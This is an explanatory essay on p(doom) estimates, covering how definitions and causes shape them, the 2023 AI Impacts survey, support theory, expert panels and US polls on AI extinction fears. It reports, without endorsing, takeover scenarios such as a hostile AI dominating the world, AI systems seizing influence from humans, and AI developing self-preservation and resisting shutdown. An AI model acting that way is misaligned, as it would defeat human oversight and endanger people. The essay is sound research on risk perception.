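Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" is a p(doom), a person's estimated probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. The expression probably dates from 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. For years it was shorthand, and partly a dark joke, among AI researchers and the forum's users. Newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning publicly about AI.

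Published estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who considers it effectively zero. Those two would disagree under any definition of doom. But many of the estimates in between differ partly because people had different outcomes, periods or conditions in mind.

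### What counts as doom

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Some people mean something vaguer. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

One person's probability of doom can more than double depending on how doom is defined. In 2023 Paul Christiano gave about a 50 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but about a 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover. A newspaper headline used the larger figure as the chance that AI ends in "doom", so a reader who took doom to mean a takeover would have come away with more than twice Christiano's estimate for that outcome. In October 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a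 range of 5 to 50 per cent, depending on the definition. He counted scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role, which include misuse and structural risk as well as misalignment.

Bengio's estimate of about 20 per cent, from 2023, also combines causes. One of his inputs was a 50 per cent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade. Another was a better-than-even chance that either AI systems or humans would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. This second input covers both misalignment and misuse, and the published figure doesn't show how much he assigned to each.

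Estimates also differ in the time spans they cover and the conditions they assume. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman 2026) collects some recent estimates of the risk of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 per cent without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Elsewhere, Irving has made his estimate conditional on someone building superintelligence. A person who agreed with him but saw only a 40 per cent chance of that happening would put the overall risk at about 20 per cent.

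Even with a fixed definition, one person can give two different answers. Hinton has said that his own impression is above 50 per cent, but he lowers it to the more familiar 10 to 20 per cent once he takes other people's views into account.

### Adding up the causes

Suppose a forecaster has settled on a definition of doom and a time period. The forecaster can combine the probabilities of doom from misalignment (p₁), misuse (p₂) and structural risk (p₃) into a total in two simple ways.

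The forecaster could assign each catastrophe to whichever cause brings it about first. Each catastrophe is then counted once, so the total is the sum, p₁ + p₂ + p₃. Alternatively, each p could be the probability that a cause would produce a catastrophe if the others did not exist. If the causes are also independent, so that learning whether one produces a catastrophe doesn't change the probabilities for the others, the chance of avoiding all three is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃). The total for any number of causes is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where ∏ means "multiply together".

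When the probabilities are small, adding them gives almost the same result as the independence formula. With 8, 1 and 1 per cent, the sum is 10 per cent and the formula gives 9.8. With 40, 30 and 20 per cent, the sum is 90 per cent but the formula gives 66, because it counts each case once even when two or three causes would each have been enough.

The causes of AI catastrophe are unlikely to be independent. Fast progress in AI would make terrorists, dictators and misaligned systems more capable at the same time, and a competent regulator might restrain all of them. When causes tend to occur together, the total probability is usually lower than the independence formula implies. If nothing is assumed about how the causes are related, the total could be anywhere from the largest single probability to the sum of all of them, capped at 100 per cent.

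A total also conceals how the forecaster divides it. Imagine two forecasters who both say 10 per cent and who both assign each catastrophe to its first cause:

| | Misalignment | Misuse | Structural | Total | Total if misuse halves | Total if misalignment halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 8% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 9.5% | 6% |
| Forecaster B | 1% | 8% | 1% | 10% | 6% | 9.5% |

A measure that halves misuse, perhaps tighter control over the materials for bioweapons, lowers A's total by half a point and B's by four points. It is worth eight times as much to B. If the measure is expensive, A may reasonably oppose it and B may reasonably support it, although a journalist who asked both for their p(doom) would report that they agree. (The true reductions are very slightly smaller, since a world that avoids a misuse catastrophe is still exposed to the other causes.)

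Averaging the two forecasts doesn't help, because it gives 4.5 per cent for misalignment, 4.5 per cent for misuse and 1 per cent for structural causes, a split that neither forecaster believes.

For some decisions the total is enough. A measure that halved the risk from each of the three causes would lower both forecasts to 5 per cent, so A and B would have no reason to disagree about its benefits. The total is also useful for deciding whether AI deserves attention at all. How the total is split among the causes matters when choosing between measures that act on different causes.

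### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known expert estimates come from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those contacted. The answers are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but AI began to solve problems of that kind in 2026.

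Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction. All three were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so even the most specific version combined extinction with disempowerment, which everybody might survive.

| What causes the outcome | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
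| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. One newspaper can therefore quote the mean and report 16 per cent, while another quotes the median of the same answers and reports 5 per cent.

The second row should not be higher than the first. If people lose control of advanced AI and die out as a result, then AI advances caused their extinction, so the second question covers only some of the cases in the first. Yet its mean answer was 3.2 points higher and its median was twice as high. The standard error of the difference between the means is about 1.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 wave of the survey, with about 150 respondents for each question, produced a gap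 in the same direction, with 20.5 per cent for the second question and 15.7 per cent for the first. Adding a 100-year limit also narrows the first question, and that version had a lower mean, as logic requires.

Each respondent saw only one version, so the contradiction is between the groups' answers. Grace and colleagues don't explain the gap, though they acknowledge that wording effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of the forecasts. They mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were far lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples.

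### Support theory and the unpacking effect

People tend to judge an event more likely when someone spells out its possible causes. This unpacking effect seems like a natural explanation for the survey result, since "inability to control", unlike "AI advances", specifies how AI might end humanity.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained the effect by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has a support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. When A competes with an alternative B, the judged probability of A is

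P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

A second rule covers unpacking, and Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, illustrate it with causes of death. Let H be "homicide", Hₐ "homicide by an acquaintance" and Hₛ "homicide by a stranger". Then

s(H) ≤ s(Hₐ or Hₛ) ≤ s(Hₐ) + s(Hₛ).

The word "homicide" has no more support than a list of its two kinds, and the list has no more than the combined support for the two kinds judged separately. A list may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make them pay more attention to ones they already knew about.

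Suppose, with invented numbers, that "AI causes extinction" has a support of 1 and "AI does not cause extinction" has a support of 9. The judged probability of extinction is then 1/10, or 10 per cent. Rewording the question can change this answer without telling the person anything new about AI. If the question lists bioweapons, rogue agents and war, and this doubles the support for extinction, the answer rises to 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If it instead lists many ways things could go well, and this doubles the support for survival, the answer falls to 1/19, or about 5 per cent.

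Experiments support the basic pattern. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* describes one by Rottenstreich and Tversky in which participants read about a criminal trial. Some judged the probability that it would not end in a guilty verdict. Others judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury", which is the same event, and their median answer was higher. Koehler and colleagues asked 115 students and staff at Stanford how likely it was that a student had each of four majors, given a course the student had taken. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent because every student had exactly one of the majors. For all but seven participants, they added up to more. Earlier studies had found the same excess in physicians and options traders, so expertise does not reliably prevent it.

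Support theory still doesn't explain the AI Impacts result. Its second rule compares a whole with a list of its parts, or with the sum of the parts, and doesn't cover whether one part alone should seem more likely than the whole. The researchers who answered the question about control saw only one way AI might cause extinction, not a list of all the ways.

The error described in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates, 1989) is a closer match. People very often judged "A or B" less likely than one of the two alone, which is impossible, and their answers looked as if they had averaged the two likelihoods. Suppose a researcher gives loss of control a 20 per cent chance of ending humanity and all other AI causes together 5 per cent. The total must be at least 20 per cent, but someone who averages would say 12.5. If respondents to the AI Impacts survey did the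 same, they gave lower answers to the broad question because it also brought less plausible causes to mind. This is only a plausible guess, because Carlson and Yates used questions that named both A and B, while the broad AI Impacts question named no causes. Some respondents may also have misread the narrower question as asking what would happen if people had already lost control.

Answers to another question in the survey fit support theory better. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9 per cent, lower than for any of the three extinction questions. The question assumed very capable AI and included bad outcomes other than extinction, which should have raised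 the figure. Spelling out four alternatives may have lowered it, as the theory predicts. However, the median was 5 per cent, the same as for the broad extinction question, and in 2022 the mean had been 14 per cent, so the effect is not consistent.

Unpacking a category, or listing what it includes, doesn't always raise estimates of its probability. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, by Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, found that listing typical examples made no difference and that listing unusual ones lowered the estimate. If most people already think of rogue AI when they hear "AI causes extinction", naming it may add nothing, and naming a less familiar cause, such as a gradual loss of influence, may make extinction seem less likely. A test on AI researchers would need to give some the bare question, some the same question with its causes listed,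 and others one cause each. A higher total from the listed version would not show which version was more accurate, because a bare question can lead people to forget real dangers.

### What else the researchers worried about

Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86 per cent choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion at 79 per cent. The share was 73 per cent both for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. It was 71 per cent for worsening economic inequality.

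So most of these researchers took seriously at least two threats that the usual picture of a rogue AI leaves out. But the scale measures concern, and Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may cause concern because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. The two threats tied at 73 per cent could therefore differ greatly in probability. A respondent might consider AI-assisted dictatorship almost certain and an engineered plague improbable but far deadlier, and rate both as extreme concerns. The percentages therefore don't show how much of the 16.2 per cent comes from each cause.

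When AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent figures in the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) still used the 2023 numbers for comparison, and reported a mean of 50.5 per cent among a self-selected audience at Harvard.

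### Researchers who divided the risk

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that an existential catastrophe had happened because of AI, and to divide 100 per cent among the ways it might have come about. Unlike AI Impacts, it did not ask how likely such a catastrophe was. Of the 135 people contacted, 75 replied.

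The respondents chose among five scenarios and "other". In the first, a single AI system with hostile goals rapidly becomes able to dominate the world. In the second, many AI systems learn to seek influence and eventually take it from humans. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. The fourth is a war between humans that AI makes worse, and the fifth is deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

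The median shares for the five scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and "other" received 20. (Medians, unlike means, need not add up to 100.) Few respondents thought the options were about equally likely, even though the medians are close together. Nearly two-thirds gave at least three of the options 10 per cent or less, and at least one respondent gave each scenario 70 per cent or more. Forecasters A and B therefore have real counterparts, and the medians hide them just as an average would. Most respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

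The median respondent gave a combined share of 50 per cent to the first three scenarios, which all involve AI systems with the wrong goals. Even specialists, then, attributed only about half of the risk to misalignment. The survey took place in 2020, and opinions may have changed a good deal since.

Shares like these could in principle break a p(doom) down by cause. The probability of a catastrophe from a given cause is the total probability multiplied by that cause's share, so a total of 10 per cent and a share of 12.5 per cent would give 1.25 per cent. But it would be wrong to multiply the AI Impacts total by these shares, because the two surveys asked different people about different outcomes. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently. A reader pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war that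 a well-designed AI, built in time, would have prevented. The researchers confirmed that they had meant to include such cases and regretted not making this clear. They also conceded that their scenarios were not perfectly exclusive, although dividing the risk into shares requires them to be.

Field used a survey to look for the beliefs behind the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 responded. The respondents, mostly academic researchers in machine learning, rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated. People in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

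The "tool" group knew less about AI safety research. Overall, 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, one of the premises of the argument for an AI takeover, or had only heard of it. Field suggests that explaining such concepts better would improve the debate. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the correlation doesn't establish that reading made them worry. Only about ten respondents (9 per cent) were safety researchers, the group that disagreed most strongly that people can always switch AI off.

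Field's statements about control concern misalignment, so they don't show what members of the "tool" group think about the other threats. A terrorist or a dictator would want a tool that reliably obeys its owner. Someone could completely reject the idea of a rogue AI and still expect AI to make tyranny permanent. That person's p(doom) could be low or high, depending on whether they count permanent tyranny as doom.

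### Panels from 2025 and 2026

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to giving a separate probability for each cause. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The 272 participants rated 24 risks from AI, each covering only those within their expertise. For each risk, they estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, first if governments and companies carried on as usual and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

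| Risk | As usual | With precautions | Nearest of the four threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Bioweapon uplift or misaligned agents |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Bioweapon uplift |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | Power concentration |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | Misaligned agents |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | None; a structural cause of several |

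Authoritarian manipulation falls mainly under another of the 24 risks, which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines as large-scale disinformation, surveillance, censorship and propaganda. Of all the experts, 22 per cent included this risk among their three greatest concerns, compared with 27 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and 24 per cent for power centralisation.

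None of these figures is a p(doom), because an outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, caused over $100 billion in damage or did comparable harm to something intangible such as democracy. A cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify if the damage exceeded $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

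Adding the figures up does not give an overall probability either. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the sum would exceed 180 per cent. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against both calculations, since they did not ask about the joint probability and expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated. The categories also overlap, as when an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon counts under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. On these numbers alone, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 21.5 to 100 per cent.

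The experts expected precautions to cut the risk from competitive dynamics by more than half, but the risk from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One participant explained that those who build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical fixes alone cannot easily reverse this. However, the study didn't specify the precautions, so the experts may have imagined different ones.

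The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting. Between May and June 2026, they estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the world's population dies within five years. The experts' median estimate was 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100 if AI develops slowly up to 2030, and 5 and 10 per cent if it develops rapidly. The last figure is similar to Hubinger's, but his was for the death of everyone within a decade.

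The institute did not divide this estimate by cause. It did ask about the causes of a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert thought such an event 62 per cent likely by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. This ranking is a poor guide to the causes of a global catastrophe, because it is not obvious how an accident that kills 50 people could kill 800 million.

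The panel estimated the danger to democracy separately. The median expert gave about a 25 per cent chance that, if progress is rapid, at least four of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, up from two today. That could be a step towards permanent dictatorship, but it would add nothing to the institute's estimate for a global catastrophe, which counts only deaths.

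## What opinion polls measure, and how questions could separate the threats

Pollsters usually ask the public about AI and extinction without naming a cause, so their results combine different fears, as a p(doom) does. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, went further. It found that 73 per cent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned.

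The pollsters also asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it. A majority, 52 per cent, chose humans, although Coxon and Hubinger had warned only three weeks earlier about AI that nobody can control. Another 33 per cent chose agents, 12 per cent gave no opinion, and 2 per cent said humanity would not be harmed. Since only 33 per cent chose agents, at least 40 per cent of adults were concerned about human survival but did not choose agents as the greater worry.

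The 52 per cent who chose humans don't necessarily expect humans to end humanity with AI. The second question was about harm, and some respondents may have been thinking of fraud or fake videos. The "humans" option also covered three of the four threats, since terrorists, would-be dictators and governments are all humans using AI, while agents had their own option. If the three had been separate options and had split the 52 per cent evenly, each would have had about 17 per cent, and agents would have come first.

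Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about rogue AI agents. The figures show only that more Americans chose the first worry, because someone who finds humans slightly more worrying counts the same as someone who thinks rogue agents are science fiction.

### Results from 16 to 75 per cent

In Politico's poll of 13–15 September 2026, respondents rated the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent called it "almost certain", 20 per cent significant and 26 per cent moderate. These add up to the 63 per cent in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Landymore (2026) covered the same poll in *The Majority of Americans Are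 Now Terrified of AI*. But "moderate" is a mild word, and without the people who chose it the total is 37 per cent, well short of a majority.

Other American polls have produced both higher and lower figures. The highest is from Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), in which three in four Democrats and Republicans alike believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The lowest is from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which people could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 16 per cent chose "robots / artificial intelligence".

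Even polls that used the word "likely" got different results. In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo, 53 per cent thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity (Android Central, 2025). Seven months later, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The table also includes an April 2023 YouGov poll whose question pollsters have since repeated.

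| Poll | Date | Sample (US) | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 adults | How concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Axios | July 2023 | 1,001 people | Whether AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | About 75% yes |
| YouGov | August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | Up to three likely causes of extinction, from a list | 16% chose AI |
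| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely it was that AI would destroy humanity | 53% likely |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely it was that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico | September 2026 | 2,064 adults | The size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Adults | How concerned they were that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

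Changes in opinion explain only a little of this range. In 2023 alone, the results were 46 per cent in April, about 75 per cent in July and 43 per cent in November, when YouGov (2023) repeated its April question. It is very unlikely that 30 per cent of Americans became afraid of extinction in the spring and recovered by the autumn. The July question was easier to agree with because it was about whether AI "could eventually" pose a threat, while the YouGov question was about AI causing the end of the human race.

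Quinnipiac's wording resembles that of the July 2023 question, and "could", "potentially" and "threaten" each make it easier to agree. The results are also close, at 73 per cent for Quinnipiac and 75 per cent in July 2023. A journalist who instead compared Quinnipiac's figure with YouGov's 46 per cent from 2023 would report a sharp rise in fear rather than no change.

The only safe way to track opinion over time is to repeat the same question. On YouGov's wording, concern fell from 46 per cent in April 2023 to 36 per cent in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. It has since risen, mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives, moving from 45 to 44. Liberals may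 have become more afraid of superintelligence, or of what companies and the present government might do with AI. The question doesn't distinguish between these fears, although they would lead to different demands.

People also mix up poll results because the numbers happen to match. Ten days before Quinnipiac's release, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults produced two results of 73 per cent, neither of them about extinction. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 73 per cent thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, and that the same share thought safe development was more important than keeping a lead over other countries.

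### "Concerned", "likely" and "realistic"

In these polls, as in the survey of AI researchers, "concerned" can refer to probability or to severity. A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed this ambiguity in YouGov's question. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million could truthfully answer "not at all concerned" because extinction is so unlikely, or "very concerned" because it would be so terrible.

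YouGov's second poll of April 2023 shows how far concern and perceived likelihood can diverge. In it, 1,000 adult citizens judged how likely each of nine possible causes of extinction was and how concerned they were about it. While 62 per cent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, only 42 per cent were concerned about it. Some believers may expect such an end and welcome it, or see no point in worrying about something they can't prevent. For AI the two figures were nearly equal, at 44 per cent for likelihood and 46 per cent for concern. That could easily be a coincidence, because those who found it likely were not necessarily those who were concerned.

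"Likely" is a better word for measuring a belief about the future, but the question needs a time limit. In the same YouGov poll, 18 per cent thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, and 51 per cent thought so for the next thousand years. When a question has no time limit, respondents choose one for themselves. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, polled 2,444 adults about the risk of extinction within 10 years and within 50.

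The missing date may be one reason Yahoo's figure was twice The Argument's. The outcomes in the questions also differed, since "destroy humanity", unlike "go extinct", could mean a ruined civilisation with survivors. The samples differed too (all adults in one poll, registered voters in the other), so it is impossible to say how much each difference contributed.

Another answer in the Yahoo poll makes the 53 per cent harder to interpret. Android Central reports that 61 per cent thought AI would probably keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. The two shares add up to 114 per cent, so if everybody answered both questions, at least 14 per cent of the sample found both outcomes likely. These people may have been picturing terrorists or generals with a powerful tool, which would make their answers consistent, or they may have been agreeing with whatever the pollster suggested. Either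 way, they don't share Hubinger's fear of superintelligence, although a headline about the 53 per cent would imply that they do.

YouGov used yet another word in the United Kingdom when it asked, in its daily question for 10 September 2026, whether AI "ending all human life" was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. "Realistic" can mean that something will probably happen, or that it deserves to be taken seriously, for which a 2 per cent chance would be enough. The question is at least exact about severity, because "all human life" excludes outcomes in which some people survive or live under a permanent dictatorship.

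### How naming a cause changes the answer

Early in its second poll of 2023, before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked respondents about the end of the human race, and 43 per cent were concerned. Later in the same interview, 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, 53 per cent about a pandemic and 46 per cent about AI. Anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also be concerned that humanity will end, yet more people expressed concern when a cause was named, much as in the AI Impacts survey.

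Prompting also produces concern about things that few people would think of themselves. In the same poll, 25 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race, and one person in ten was concerned about all nine causes. When respondents could pick only three causes in August 2025, 2 per cent picked an alien invasion. The figures for nuclear weapons and AI fell proportionally much less, from 66 to 55 per cent and from 46 to 16 per cent. Many people will probably say they are somewhat concerned about any disaster a pollster mentions, and choosing from a list probably removes most of these weak concerns. That is a more likely explanation than Americans losing their fear of aliens in the more than two years between the polls.

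The August 2025 list treats nuclear war, pandemics and AI as separate threats, although they can overlap. A person who fears an AI-designed virus could tick "a pandemic", "robots / artificial intelligence", or both. The second label also suggests physical robots. So the 16 per cent figure probably leaves out some people who fear AI-assisted bioweapons and has little to do with misuse in general. Three per cent picked a zombie apocalypse, some presumably as a joke or at random, and answers this rare don't mean much in any online poll.

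Even fewer people name AI when they aren't given a list. In a British survey that asked people to name likely causes of human extinction in their own words, only about 9 per cent named AI. Prompted polls of the same public would produce far higher figures. The 9 per cent are people who think of AI unaided, but many of the rest would sincerely agree that AI is dangerous once reminded of it, so neither kind of poll is simply wrong. Politicians need the unprompted figure to know what voters will bring up to canvassers, but may learn more from a prompted one about how voters would react to a campaign about AI.

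Answers to open questions also show that people often mean something different by "AI" than researchers do. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 per cent named chatbots and 8 per cent gave answers about robots and science fiction. In a poll by Civiqs (2025), two-thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe, and the main reason they gave in their own words was inaccuracy. A chatbot giving wrong answers is very different from any of the four threats. Pollsters who ask about "AI safety" should therefore not assume that the public connects the phrase with catastrophe.

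### Concern and salience

The Argument's poll measured belief and also salience, which is how important people rate an issue compared with others. Of the 27 per cent who thought extinction likely, nearly all left AI out when they chose their two most important issues. Those who left it out made up 25 per cent of all voters, the figure in the headline. According to the headline, these voters "don't care", but a person can care about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first.

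Only 6 per cent of voters ranked AI among their top two issues. The 27 per cent who thought AI was likely to cause extinction included 25 per cent who didn't rank it that high, leaving about 2 per cent who did. So roughly two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI in their top two did not think it was likely to cause extinction. The poll doesn't show why they ranked it so high, though jobs are an obvious possibility.

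Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger from AI will seem theoretical to voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that their opinions could then change quickly. Jain compares this with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022. The Argument ran its poll in May and June 2026, before Coxon resigned, so the 6 per cent figure may be out of date.

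### Questions about particular threats

Pollsters have sometimes asked about individual threats, but rarely side by side. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried in September that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which fairly describes misaligned agents. In an earlier poll by CBS News (2026), 78 per cent said that AI companies want to give themselves more power. Of these polls, it came closest to measuring concern about power concentration, but not very close. Most companies want more power in their markets, so respondents could agree without imagining that a company might take over a state.

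The closest equivalent for authoritarian manipulation comes from a YouGov survey about technology in general. It found that 76 per cent of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on government surveillance, and 41 per cent were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. These figures don't show whether people fear tyranny more than extinction, because the surveillance question covered any level of harm and the extinction question covered only the most extreme. Someone who dislikes cameras that read number plates would be among the 76 per cent.

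Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) offered an early alternative in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. They asked AI experts and registered American voters to rate the likelihood and the impact of 18 specific risks, from bias and misinformation to the collapse of civilisation. Separate ratings avoid the ambiguity of the word "concerned" and show whether two risks worry people for the same reason.

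The voters thought the risks both more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and they wanted slower development of AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that policymakers should balance their efforts across all classes of large-scale risk instead of favouring either present or distant ones. That conclusion depends on voters having real opinions about each risk. If some of them based all 18 ratings on a general dislike of AI, the results would look much the same.

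### How to ask about the threats separately

The simplest improvement is to ask one question about each threat, so that respondents can say they are worried about all four, one or none. The disadvantage is that some agreeable respondents will say they are concerned about everything. Pollsters can estimate how common this is by adding an item that hardly anyone takes seriously, such as aliens, and using it as a baseline. They also need to describe a similar level of harm in each item, or they will repeat the mistake of comparing ordinary surveillance with extinction.

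Forced choice, which Quinnipiac used, solves the problem of agreeable respondents because nobody can choose everything. But it hides people who fear both options about equally. If everyone in a country were terrified of both bioweapons and rogue agents but found bioweapons slightly worse, a forced choice would produce 100 per cent for bioweapons and zero for agents, and a reader might think nobody feared rogue agents. Adding a "both equally" answer would help, although people could also choose it to avoid thinking about the question. The Quinnipiac result also shows that the way pollsters group the threats can decide which one comes first.

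Respondents could instead divide 100 points among the causes, as Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had AI researchers do. This shows degrees of worry that a forced choice conceals. Someone might give 45 points to bioweapons, 40 to rogue agents and 15 to dictators. But the method is demanding, and even the specialists had little confidence in their own answers. People who have never considered the matter may give every option the same number of points just to finish. Misuse would then get 50 points if the options were "people misusing AI" and "AI acting on its own", and 75 if the pollster split misuse into three kinds. The unpacking effect would also tend to raise the total for misuse when it is split.

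The points also have to add up to 100 however worried the respondent is, so the pollster needs another question about the overall level of risk. Because the causes overlap, a respondent who fears that a misaligned system will release a pathogen has no good way to divide the points.

An open question should come before any prompted ones, because reading a list of threats would influence people's answers. The main weakness of open questions is that people write very little. "Robots" might mean killer drones under a general's command or machines in revolt, and "China" might refer to a war, an AI race or a surveillance state. Pollsters could follow up by asking who or what would cause the harm, but they would still have to sort thousands of short answers into categories, and the people sorting them would sometimes disagree. Recent news also affects open answers. In September 2026, many people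 would probably have mentioned an Anthropic researcher's warning despite not holding that view a month earlier.

A split-ballot experiment measures the effect of a question's wording by giving different versions to random groups of respondents. YouGov ran one in April 2023 on a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. When the question included no arguments, 57 per cent supported a pause. Support was 61 per cent when the question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause and quoted their fears, and 60 per cent when it also quoted the critics. YouGov concluded that the wording made little difference.

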